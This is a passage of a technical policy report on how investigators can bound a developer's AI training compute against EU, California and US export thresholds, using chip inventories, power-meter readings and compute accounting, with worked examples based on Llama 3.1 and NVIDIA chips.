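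The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the number format. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 such chips.

TPP measures capacity, whereas the AI Act and SB 53 count operations over the whole of training. For the US rule, an investigator needs to know how many chips the affected customers can use, but not how heavily the chips were used or for how long. The investigator can get that number from inventories and allocation logs without assuming anything about utilisation, so in this respect the rule suits fixed records better than a training threshold does.

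If 750 of these chips ran for a year at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A data centre within the US limit could therefore supply enough compute in about a year to train a model close to the EU threshold.

The threshold also applies across "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work as a single system. If one site supplied 700 of the example chips to Chinese companies and a linked site supplied another 100, the total would be 12.8 million TPP, over the limit even though neither site would exceed it alone. An investigator would need allocation logs from both sites and evidence of whether they operate as one system.

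The rule also covers later changes of use, so a single check at the time of sale would not be enough. A data centre might buy chips to serve European customers and later rent them to a Chinese company. The inventory would not change, but the allocation logs and bills would show a new customer account.

Neither record would necessarily identify the company behind that account, since a Chinese parent company could rent the chips through a foreign subsidiary. Avellar and Grunewald recommend more thorough checks on high-risk chip buyers, including their owners, subsidiaries and directors. Cloud companies would need similar information about their customers to work out whose chips count towards the 12 million TPP.

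## Calculating a ceiling from chips and time

With a chip inventory and two dates, an investigator can calculate the most computing that a site could have done between those dates. The calculation assumes that every installed chip ran for the whole period, at its full peak rate, in the fastest number format it supports:

ceiling = installed chips × peak rate in the fastest format × length of the period

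The ceiling comes from the hardware-based formula with utilisation set to 100%. A site with several types of chip needs a separate calculation for each type, and chips delivered partway through the period count only from their delivery date. If a site had 10,000 chips all year and received another 10,000 on 1 July, the total is about 15,000 chip-years.

The result is an upper bound because it assumes that the site runs all its chips at their peak rate, 24 hours a day, and the site cannot exceed any of these limits. If the inputs are right, actual compute use cannot be higher than this ceiling, whereas NIOSH's formula for missed dose leaves a 5% chance that the true dose is higher than the estimate.

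### Conditions for a valid ceiling

The inventory must be complete, because even small omissions matter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that an operator could split a large training run across several small data centres, and that it may be hard to exempt even sites with a few hundred or a few thousand chips. A thousand H100s, which are widely used NVIDIA chips, have a 16-bit ceiling of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP over a year, so an inventory that leaves them out could miss compute equal to three times the EU threshold.

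The peak rate must also be right. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a chip maker could collude with the developer, especially if both are from the same country. An inspector could compare the chip with a known reference chip or, for more precision, strip away its layers and scan the circuits. An owner might also run chips at a higher clock speed than the maker intended, which would increase operations per second but use more power and wear the chips out faster.

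The developer may also have rented chips from a cloud company, or used another company's model over the internet during training. Erben and colleagues note that if the rule counts work on machines outside the developer's control, the hardware-based method cannot capture it. A similar problem arises when a company modifies an existing model. If it fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on a handful of chips, the ceiling calculated from those chips is tiny, but SB 53 also counts the original training run.

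Finally, the period must cover the whole run. Erben and colleagues report that large runs usually last two to four months and that experts think they are unlikely to exceed a year. An investigator who does not know the dates could therefore assume a full year, but that might be too short for a developer that trains its models continuously, with no clear start or end.

The ceiling on compute needs no equivalent of the position correction, but a list of radioactive sources can't cap a worker's dose in the same way, because the dose depends on where the worker stood. In the earlier invented example, a small source produced 8 µSv/h at a distance of 3 m. By the inverse-square law, it would produce 7,200 µSv/h at 10 cm, enough for a worker there to reach the British annual limit of 20 mSv in less than three hours. Assuming that distance for all 160 working hours in the month gives 1,152 mSv, which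 is too high to be useful. A practical upper bound on dose therefore requires evidence about people's movements, which was often the weak point in the reconstructions for veterans of nuclear tests.

### A test on Llama 3.1

The ceiling can be tested on a training run whose compute is known. Meta reports that it trained Llama 3.1 405B for 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s. NVIDIA gives the chip's peak rate as 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit format, so the ceiling is:

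30.84 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 = 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Meta declared 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The 16-bit ceiling is 2.9 times as high. The H100 can also work in 8-bit format at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, which doubles the ceiling to 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The 8-bit figure is the true ceiling because the strict calculation uses the fastest format the chip supports. Both ceilings are above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, although the declared figure is well below it.

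Meta's other published figures explain most of the gap. Its chips achieved 38% to 43% of their 16-bit peak rate, depending on the stage of training, and the run made useful progress for more than 90% of the elapsed time. Assuming 41% utilisation and 90% useful time lowers the 16-bit ceiling to about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which almost exactly matches the more detailed count by Erben and colleagues. The match is partly luck, because Meta gives only a minimum for the useful time.

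The test is also easier than a real investigation would be, because it starts from Meta's own record of the chip-hours used for one model (30.84 million). That kind of record might be missing. An investigator with fixed records would have to start from something broader. Meta used up to 16,384 chips from a cluster of about 24,600, and with 16,384 chips the run would have taken at least 78 days. The next table shows how the ceiling rises as the starting record gets broader.

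| Starting record | 16-bit ceiling (FLOP) | 8-bit ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours for the 405B model | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Chip-hours for all three Llama 3.1 models | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| Every chip in the cluster for 78 days | 1.6 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| 350,000 H100s for 78 days | 2.3 × 10^27 | 4.7 × 10^27 |

The last row uses the number of H100s that Meta has publicly announced, as cited by Erben and colleagues. Meta may not have had them all at the time of the run, but the row gives an idea of the ceiling that a company-wide inventory would yield. The 16-bit ceiling is about 60 times the declared figure.

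### Makers' figures and sparsity

The easiest way to lower an inflated ceiling is to check the peak rate. NVIDIA's specification for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit format and 3,958 trillion in 8-bit, both marked with an asterisk. *H100*, the University of Tübingen's specification page for users of its computing cluster, explains that the marked values assume sparsity and the rates without it are half as high.

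Sparsity here means setting half the model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip the calculations involving them. The higher rate counts the skipped calculations as if the chip had done them. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only operations on non-zero parameters. Under that rule, the lower (dense) rate is a safe maximum even for a run that used sparsity.

An investigator who used the highest number in the specification would get a ceiling of 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP for the Llama run, almost 12 times the declared value. The rates are easy to confuse because 1,979 trillion is both the sparse 16-bit rate and the dense 8-bit rate. Meta reports 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip at 41% utilisation, which implies a peak of about 980 trillion, so it must have used the dense 16-bit rate.

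A chip's dense rate is not always half its headline sparse rate. For its newer Rubin chip, NVIDIA lists a 4-bit rate of 50 × 10^15 FLOP per second with sparsity and 35 × 10^15 without it.

### The choice of number format

Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits. Erben and colleagues still recommend counting every operation equally, whatever its format, because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well in 32-bit and 16-bit formats. As a result, a developer that switches to a smaller format can reach a compute threshold sooner on the same chips.

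On the H100, the choice between 16-bit and 8-bit format changes the ceiling by a factor of two. On the Rubin, the choice of format can change it almost ninefold, because the dense rates are 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit format, 17.5 × 10^15 in 8-bit and 35 × 10^15 in 4-bit. A rack of 72 Rubin chips reaches a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP after 402 days in 16-bit format, but after 46 days in 4-bit.

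Developers can now train models in 4-bit format. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a model with 12 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, whose results closely matched those of an 8-bit version. Training it took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP by the parameter-based formula, a fourteenth of the EU threshold. A later comparison of methods, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), found that some layers must stay in a more precise format to preserve accuracy at scale, so runs described as 4-bit are likely to use a mix of formats.

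Even a small share of slower work lowers the ceiling considerably. Suppose a Rubin chip does 90% of its operations in 4-bit format and 10% in 16-bit. For every 100 × 10^15 operations, the 4-bit work takes at least 2.57 seconds and the 16-bit work at least 2.5 seconds. The combined peak rate is therefore 19.7 × 10^15 FLOP per second, 44% below the 4-bit rate.

An investigator would need reliable evidence of the mixture to use that lower rate. When several models with different formats share the same chips, Erben and colleagues advise applying the peak rate of the smallest format in use to all of the computation. They accept that this may overestimate the total.

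Their advice still requires evidence of which formats the developer used. An inventory may be enough for older chips that don't support the smaller formats. For newer chips, the investigator needs the training code or the settings of the run, since inventories and bills don't normally record the format. Without that evidence, it is safest to assume the developer used the fastest format the chip supports.

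### How much of the peak rate a run can reach

Training language models typically achieves 20% to 60% utilisation. Applying that range to Llama's 16-bit ceiling gives 2.2 to 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes the declared value and lies entirely between the EU and California thresholds. Across all kinds of AI work, however, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts utilisation between below 1% and around 90%, so an investigator who does not know what a cluster was used for cannot assume the narrower range.

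For an upper bound, the investigator needs the highest utilisation the developer could plausibly have achieved, not an average. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could multiply a customer's total peak rate by the time available and an assumed average utilisation, and they describe the result as an upper bound on the size of a training run. This holds only if the chips' actual utilisation was no higher than the assumed average.

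*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests basing the utilisation figure on results from similar work on similar clusters, or on a theoretical model of the run. Results from a single developer are not enough. When NVIDIA tested the full Llama 3.1 405B model in 16-bit format on 576 to 2,304 H100s, it achieved 54% to 56% utilisation, compared with Meta's 38% to 43%. A regulator that had treated Meta's best result as the maximum would have set its limit too low. A long run might not match NVIDIA's results, though, because the tests lasted only 50 training steps and used far fewer chips than Meta did.

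The same tests show that utilisation depends on the number format. In 8-bit, NVIDIA achieved 39% to 43% utilisation. The chips' peak rate was twice as high as in 16-bit, but they processed tokens only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. At the 8-bit peak rate and 60% utilisation, Meta's chip-hours would give 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, above the California threshold. With NVIDIA's best 8-bit result for the full model, the total would be 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold.

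That is too close to the threshold to clear a developer. A utilisation of 46% would cross it, and NVIDIA reached 45% in a test on a cut-down version of the model. Engineers may find ways to do better. Once an investigator replaces the 100% utilisation assumed in the ceiling with a benchmark result, the resulting figure is an upper bound only if nobody has beaten that benchmark.

Utilisation figures can also differ in what they include. To save memory, developers sometimes discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Hardware FLOP utilisation includes this repeated work, but model FLOP utilisation does not. If a developer repeats the whole prediction step, which takes 2 of the usual 6 FLOP per parameter and token, the chips perform 8 FLOP for every 6 in the parameter-based formula. A model FLOP utilisation of 40% then corresponds to a hardware FLOP utilisation of 53%. The ceiling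 is high enough to cover both, but an investigator who lowers it must use the measure that matches the legal definition of training compute. Meta did not need to recalculate results for most of its run.

### Downtime

Large runs stop often. Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days, 419 of them unexpected, or about one every three hours. Automated systems handled almost all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the failures reduced utilisation by about 1%.

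Downtime therefore lowers the ceiling much less than utilisation or number format does, but it can matter near a threshold. Meta's 16-bit ceiling would fall below 10^26 FLOP if the chips were idle for at least 9% of the recorded hours. Meta said only that useful time was "higher than 90%", so it could have been 95%, which would leave the ceiling above the threshold. The investigator would need job logs showing the length of each stoppage.

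Logs for one job don't cover the rest of the site. When a training run stops, its chips may be free to do other work. An investigator can therefore subtract the downtime from the ceiling for that run, but can subtract it from the site's ceiling only if the chips were idle. Subtracting downtime can also count the same loss twice if the developer calculated its utilisation over the whole elapsed time, including the stoppages.

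### When the ceiling settles the question

As with a worst-case radiation dose, a ceiling below the threshold ends the inquiry. In an example from Epoch AI, training the 2020 image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. At that chip's 16-bit peak rate of 125 trillion FLOP per second, the ceiling is 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/370 of the EU threshold. Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation to estimate the actual compute, but a regulator would not need that assumption to clear the model.

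Even such a simple check would add to current practice. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to verify the compute figures developers report.

The check clears only developers with few chips, and the number of chips they can have is falling as chips get faster. The table shows the most chips a developer could run for a full year and still have a ceiling below each threshold.

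| Chip and format | EU (10^25 FLOP) | California (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 320 | 3,206 |
| H100, 8-bit | 160 | 1,602 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 79 | 792 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 18 | 181 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 9 | 90 |

If the ceiling is above the threshold, the investigator has to look for evidence that would lower it, ideally starting with facts that are easy to establish and have a large effect. For Meta's run and the California threshold, the first would be the number format. Proof that the run used 16-bit throughout would halve the ceiling to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Evidence that utilisation was no higher than 60% would then lower it to 6.6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold with some margin.

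The ceiling depends on what a developer owns, so a company that trained a huge model would have the same ceiling as one that left the same chips switched off. A high ceiling therefore never proves high use. To show that a developer exceeded a threshold, a regulator needs a lower bound, which chips and time cannot provide. At 1% utilisation, Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours would amount to only 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about a ninth of the EU threshold.

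## What power meters add

Unlike the ceiling from chips and time, a site's electricity use depends on how much its chips ran, so a power reading can lower the ceiling for a site that did little work. Getting from a building's meter to a number of operations takes three steps:

1. Subtract the electricity that went to cooling, power losses and other equipment. What remains is the energy used by the AI servers, the machines that hold the chips.
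2. Divide that energy by the power of one working server to get server-hours, then multiply by the number of chips in each server to get active chip-hours.
3. Multiply the chip-hours by the FLOP that a chip performs in an hour.

Suppose a site's servers used 1 GWh (a million kilowatt-hours), and each server holds eight H100s and draws 8 kW. The servers ran for a total of 125,000 server-hours, or 1 million chip-hours. At 40% of the chips' 16-bit peak rate, that is about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a seventh of the EU threshold.

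Typical values like these suit a best estimate. For an upper bound, the investigator has to choose at every step the value that gives the most FLOP, and it is easy to choose wrongly. Subtracting more for cooling lowers the result, as does assuming that each server draws more power.

### From the building to the servers

Operators measure a data centre's overheads by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole facility divided by the energy delivered to its computing equipment. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) cites an average of 1.58 for 2023. If a building's meter shows 1.58 GWh, dividing by that average gives 1 GWh for computing.

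AI sites can be much more efficient than the industry average. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips. For each main switchboard, the planners allowed 2.7 MW for computing equipment and 0.3 MW for cooling and other mechanical systems, which implies a PUE of about 1.11. At that ratio, 1.42 of the 1.58 GWh would have gone to computing, and an investigator who used the industry average would underestimate the computing energy by 30%. The ratio also varies with the weather, since cooling takes more power in summer.

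Without separate readings for the overheads, the safe choice is to subtract nothing. The estimate of server energy would then be too high by 11% at a site like Meta's and by 58% at an average site.

Computing equipment also includes network switches, storage and ordinary processors. Meta planned for 960 W per AI chip, so the chips would draw about 80 MW, just over half of the site's capacity. Meters closer to the chips leave less power from other equipment to subtract, but they are harder to install. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a few standard meters may cover a whole data centre, while precise readings for each chip may require changes to server design. Meters on the power unit that feeds each server would be a compromise.

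Power meters can be wrong. At the Meta site, the power supplies in the racks consistently reported more power than the racks used. Overreporting makes a ceiling on compute use higher than it needs to be, but the ceiling is still valid.

### From energy to chip-hours

The maker's rated maximum is the easiest figure to find for a server's power. Using it here skews the estimate in the wrong direction, even though it looks cautious because it is the highest figure available.

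In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power draw of an eight-chip H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. In the table, a batch is the group of examples a model processes before each time its parameters are adjusted. The last column shows how many chip-hours 1 GWh would supply at each power level.

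| Activity | Median power | Chip-hours per GWh |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | None active |
| Training an image classifier, small batches | 4.68 kW | 1.71 million |
| Training the same classifier, large batches | 6.26 kW | 1.28 million |
| Training a language model with 13 billion parameters | 7.92 kW | 1.01 million |
| Stress test of all chips and processors | 8.43 kW | 0.95 million |
| Maker's rated maximum (not measured) | 10.2 kW | 0.78 million |

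The server never drew more than 8.48 kW, even in the stress test. Many estimates of AI's energy use multiply rated power by chip-hours, as *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) points out, and they tend to be too high. An investigator who divides metered energy by rated power will get too few chip-hours for the same reason.

A ceiling on chip-hours should therefore be calculated from the lowest plausible power of a working server. At 5 kW, 1 GWh supplies 1.6 million chip-hours, about twice as many as at the rated power. Even 5 kW is too high to cover the classifier trained with small batches, which drew slightly less.

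The choice of power figure can decide whether an investigator clears a developer. At the H100's 8-bit peak rate, 0.78 million chip-hours give a ceiling of 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and 1.6 million give 1.1 × 10^25. An investigator who used the rated power would get the lower ceiling and clear a developer that might have passed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An employer who relies on an uncorrected area-monitor reading can be misled in the same way.

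The lowest plausible power depends on the equipment and its settings. *Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) compared two H100 servers training the same models and found that the liquid-cooled one drew 1 to 1.5 kW less than the air-cooled one. Operators also limit their chips' power. The GB200 can draw up to 1,200 W, but Meta chose a limit of 1,020 W after testing. If chips run at that limit, dividing by 1,200 W understates the chip-hours by 15%. For planning, *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses an average of 7.3 kW for an eight-chip H100 server, which is reasonable for a best estimate of chip-hours but too high for calculating a ceiling on them.

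Idle servers complicate the calculation because they use electricity without doing work. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured four-chip H100 servers at a US national laboratory, then simulated a site with about 2,840 of them and a total rated power of 10 MW. An idle server drew 12% of its rated power. With every server busy on a mix of training jobs, the simulated site drew only about 73% of its rated power.

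The next table uses their results for a simulated year to compare the share of servers in use with the share an investigator would infer from the site's average power.

| Servers in use | Average power | Inferred from rated power | Inferred after correcting for idle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.38 MW | 24% | 19% |
| 40% | 3.56 MW | 36% | 39% |
| 60% | 4.74 MW | 47% | 58% |
| 80% | 5.91 MW | 59% | 77% |

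Estimates based on rated power are too high at the quietest site, where idle servers use much of the electricity, and too low at the others. The estimates in the last column, which assume the site draws 1.2 MW with every server idle and 7.3 MW with every server busy, are much closer, but the investigator would need to know both figures for the site's own servers and jobs. They are also slightly too low in every row, so they are usable as estimates but not as upper limits.

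Subtracting the electricity that servers use when idle can lower the ceiling on chip-hours, provided the servers were switched on. In an invented example, a site has 1,250 eight-chip H100 servers, which used 40 GWh in a year. If a working server draws at least 5 kW, the ceiling is 64 million chip-hours. If every server stayed on all year, idle power of 1.86 kW per server accounts for 20.4 GWh. The other 19.6 GWh is the extra electricity that servers used while working, at a rate of at least 3.14 kW each, so the ceiling falls to 50 million chip-hours. But if the operator switched some servers off, this correction subtracts electricity that they never used. Without proof that the servers were on, the investigator has to keep the ceiling of 64 million.

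For a busy cluster, a power meter may not lower the ceiling. Suppose Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B on eight-chip servers that drew 7.92 kW each. The 30.84 million chip-hours would have used 30.5 GWh. Assuming a draw of 5 kW per server, that energy converts to 48.9 million chip-hours, far more than the true number. Assuming the rated 10.2 kW, it converts to 23.9 million, which is below the true number and so isn't a ceiling.

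### From chip-hours to operations

A chip usually draws more power when it works harder, so power readings might also show how much of its peak rate it achieved. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, tested this with almost 3,000 single-chip training runs on six types of chip. For each type, they fitted a straight line that predicted power from utilisation. The average error was around 10%, but it fell to about 1% when they fitted a separate line for each number format and batch size.

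An investigator would have to infer utilisation from power, which produces larger errors than predicting power from utilisation. On NVIDIA's A100, each percentage point of utilisation added about 4.5 W, and predicted power was off by 11% on average. The chip drew 307 W with the largest batches, so an 11% error is 34 W, or 7.5 percentage points of utilisation. Actual utilisation was only 28%, so the estimate of FLOP would be off by more than a quarter. Knowing the number format and batch size would help, but fixed records normally include neither.

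With very small batches, power is a poor measure of computing. Processing one example at a time, the A100 drew 189 W at 0.4% utilisation. With 128 at a time, its utilisation was about 70 times as high, but its power rose by only 62%. Chips use power while they wait for data, and moving the data takes power too. In a memory-heavy test in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), the memory alone drew about 125 W on an H100 and 220 W on the newer H200. A high power reading is therefore not proof that a developer did a lot of computing.

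Some computing also uses electricity without adding to the declared total. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a run declared at 10^25 FLOP might have required the chips to perform 1.5 × 10^25 because of recalculation. Meta has tested software that runs dummy calculations while chips wait for one another, to smooth out swings in demand that could destabilise the grid. These calculations can draw nearly 800 W per chip. Like a meter that reads too high, such work raises the ceiling but doesn't make it invalid.

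Assuming the wrong number format is a bigger risk, because it can make the ceiling too low. A total in kilowatt-hours does not show which format the chips used, so without other evidence the investigator again has to assume the fastest one.

Combining the lowest plausible power with the full peak rate gives a safe upper limit, but probably one with more FLOP than any real server could deliver. In the Brookhaven tests, training the classifier took 123 kWh when the server drew 4.68 kW and only 30 kWh when it drew 6.26 kW. The server drew less power in the first case because its chips were busy only 36% of the time.

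Low power draw can also result from a deliberate power limit, which makes chips more efficient. Ardestani and colleagues projected that cutting the GB200's limit from 1,200 to 1,000 W would reduce its performance by only 5%. The chip would then do about 14% more work per unit of energy. So an investigator cannot assume that a server drawing little power was doing little computation.

A tighter ceiling would use the highest FLOP per kilowatt-hour the equipment can achieve at any setting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests combining continuous power readings with reference measurements of the chips' efficiency. Even then, the same reading may fit different amounts of work, depending on what the chip was doing.

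Reference measurements also need a margin for differences between machines. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) found that two servers that both used B200 chips differed by up to 14% in how fast they ran image models. The chip model also matters. In *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), an H200 processed 13% more tokens per second in training than an H100 when both were limited to 700 W.

Published energy figures are of limited use for testing the method because some are calculated rather than metered. *Apertus* (2025) reports that training a Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 5 GWh, or 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP per GWh. The developers calculated the energy by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed 560 W per chip, so dividing it by 560 W would only return the original chip-hours. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses the same assumption for the next version and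 leaves out idle time, which a meter would include. Testing the method properly requires a meter reading and an independent FLOP count for the same work.

### Experiments with known FLOP counts

In 2026 one researcher carried out such tests on a small scale, using power readings from the hardware's built-in sensors. The simplest version of the method uses this formula:

FLOP = (energy above idle − overhead power × time) ÷ energy per operation

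The overhead is the extra power that any job needs, regardless of how much it computes. To calibrate the formula, the researcher ran sample training jobs while software counted their FLOP, then found the values of overhead power and energy per operation that fitted best. The researcher then tested the formula by using it to estimate the FLOP of jobs not used in the calibration.

The first study used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer, and added a reading of memory activity to the formula. It used 14 of 21 jobs for calibration and the other seven for testing, and the researcher repeated this with 200 random splits. The average error was 4.5%, and the estimates were about as likely to be too high as too low. But in 59% of the splits, the estimate for at least one of the seven test jobs was off by more than 10%.

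The second study used two linked V100s, data-centre chips that are several generations old. It covered 88 workloads with models of different shapes and sizes, and the researcher ran each one ten times. The researcher again used 200 random splits, each with two-thirds of the workloads for calibration and one-third for testing.

| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Formula with power, memory activity and traffic between the chips | 15.1% |
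| Formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all three readings and the job's duration | 10.4% |

Adding the other two readings made the formula less accurate. If this holds on larger systems, verification would be easier, because power meters are simpler to install than equipment that monitors traffic between chips.

Half the workloads had errors larger than the median of 10.4%. For a ceiling, the worst underestimates matter more than the median. Workloads built to mislead the method raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst result was 41% below the true figure. An investigator would have to multiply the estimate by 1.7 to cover an error of that size, and a different tester might have found a larger error.

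The results may not carry over to a modern data centre, where thousands of newer chips work together. The models were tiny and processed random tokens instead of real text. All the V100 workloads used 16-bit numbers and kept the chips active at least 80% of the time. One person designed both the method and the attempts to mislead it, so nobody has tested it against an independent opponent.

The V100 readings covered only the chips, so that study did not have to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. It also relied on sensors that a developer would control and might falsify. If the readings are not falsified, they may be accurate enough. Vercellino and colleagues cite an error of about 5% for NVIDIA's sensors, and Enskat and Wiesner found that readings from two types of chip closely tracked an external meter, apart from a constant amount for the rest of the machine.

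### Combining several ceilings

When several ceilings are valid, the lowest one applies. If one record puts a developer's compute use at no more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another at no more than 5 × 10^24, the developer cannot have used more than 5 × 10^24. Averaging the two would raise the ceiling for no reason.

In the invented example of the 1,250 servers, the maximum use in a year is 87.6 million chip-hours based on the inventory and 64 million based on the meter. The lower maximum applies, which reduces the 16-bit ceiling from 3.1 × 10^26 to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is still above both the EU and the California thresholds, so the investigator would need more evidence to clear the developer.

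The ceilings must cover the same equipment and the same period. A meter on one of two buildings gives no ceiling for the whole site. If a developer has several sites, the investigator should find the lowest ceiling for each and then add them up:

| Site | Ceiling from inventory | Ceiling from power | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |
| B | 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
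| Total | 9 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |

The same approach works for separate months at one site. A meter might give the lower ceiling in a month when most servers were off, and the inventory might give it in a month when they were all busy.

Taking the lowest ceiling lets a single faulty record decide the result, however good the others are. If three ceilings each have a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that the lowest is too low can be as high as 15%. The investigator should therefore check the record behind the lowest ceiling most carefully, and use the next lowest if that record is unreliable.

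## Assigning a site's total to one developer and one training run

A site's ceiling covers everything its chips did, for every customer and model, whereas the EU and California thresholds apply to individual models. At the 16-bit peak rate, 100,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. A ceiling alone will therefore almost never show that the models of a developer using a site of that size are below the thresholds, even if they are all small.

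In compute accounting, the investigator starts with the most computing the site could have done, subtracts the uses that the operator has declared and inspectors have checked, and asks whether the remainder is large enough to hide a training run above the threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the same argument from the side of the operator, who tries to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

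The method also works when a developer has lost the log of a single run. If inspectors can check everything else the site did, they can subtract that compute from the site's total, and the remainder is an upper bound on what the unlogged run used.

### Counting in chip-hours

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out three versions of compute accounting. The simplest counts chip-hours:

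1. Count the chip-hours in which the site's chips were active.
2. Collect declarations of what the chips were doing, and check how many operations each declared job required.
3. Work out how many chip-hours each job explains, using the formula below.
4. Subtract the explained chip-hours from the total. What remains is the residual.

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak rate per hour × assumed utilisation)

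The investigator should assume high utilisation, because a job that ran efficiently needed fewer chip-hours and left more for undeclared work. If the investigator assumed 40% and the developer achieved 50%, the declared job needed only four-fifths of the chip-hours attributed to it, and the developer could have used the remaining fifth in secret.

Fixed records can link a site's total to one developer, but linking it to one training run requires much more access. The operator would keep saved versions of the model, the data and the settings. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen segments of the run on a separate cluster that both sides trust, and compare the results. This takes far less computing than the original run. But a developer might be able to forge results that it never computed, so inspectors would need further tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*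 estimates that the technique needs one to five years of development.

Declared non-AI uses need separate checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests asking, among other things, whether the declared use makes sense for the company. An AI developer that reported using $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations would warrant further investigation.

### How much the checked uses must cover

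Over 90 days, 100,000 H100s supply 216 million chip-hours, or about 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP at the peak 16-bit rate. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take up at least 13% of this capacity, so to rule one out, the investigator must trace about 87% of the capacity to uses that have been checked. The table shows how this required share changes with the threshold and with what the investigator assumes about the hidden run.

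| Assumption about the hidden run | Share needed to rule out 10^26 FLOP | Share needed to rule out 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, peak rate | 87.0% | 98.7% |
| 8-bit, peak rate | 93.5% | 99.4% |
| 16-bit, 55% utilisation | 76.4% | 97.6% |

The 55% in the last row is roughly what NVIDIA achieved in short 16-bit tests with Llama 3.1 405B.

An honest developer could easily fail this test. Suppose it used 140 million of the chip-hours for a declared run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, at 40% utilisation, and that other checked jobs explain all the remaining hours. The investigator assumes 55% utilisation, so credits the run with only 102 million chip-hours. The other 38 million look unexplained. At the 16-bit peak rate, they would be enough for a run of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the California threshold.

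The investigator could reasonably apply the 55% limit to the hidden run as well. The 38 million chip-hours could then have supplied at most 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the California threshold but more than seven times the EU threshold.

If declared training fills the whole site, the largest possible hidden run equals the site's capacity at the peak rate multiplied by the gap between the assumed and the achieved utilisation. In this example, the gap must be below 13 percentage points to rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP, the California threshold, and below 1.3 points to rule out one of 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold. Meta's utilisation varied by five points between stages of a single training run, so an investigator probably can't rule out a run at the EU threshold at a site this large. At a site with 10,000 chips, doing so would be as easy as ruling out a run at the California threshold is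 in this example.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that methods like this one suit situations where a small undeclared share is not a major concern. It suggests helping honest developers reach the assumed utilisation to avoid accusing them.

### Operations that chips repeat

Compute accounting can also count operations instead of chip-hours. The investigator estimates the site's total operations from power readings or other measurements and subtracts the declared operations. The difference overstates undeclared work when chips repeat operations to save memory (recomputation), because the declared total leaves out the repeats.

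*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which a developer performs 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a declared 10^25. Subtracting the declared figure leaves 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, even though there was no undeclared job. The factor of 1.5 is on the high side, since repeating the whole prediction step adds only a third to the operations.

The investigator could multiply every declaration by 1.5 to allow for recomputation. But a developer that stored its intermediate results could then hide 5 × 10^24 FLOP of secret work. The cautious choice is to allow nothing for recomputation, but this makes honest developers that recompute look suspicious. Rules could instead cap or forbid recomputation, though a ban would make training considerably less efficient. Serving users normally involves no recomputation, so the problem mostly concerns training.

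The difficulty remains when counting chip-hours, because repeated work takes time without adding to the declared operations. This lowers the developer's utilisation and widens the gap that the investigator cannot explain.

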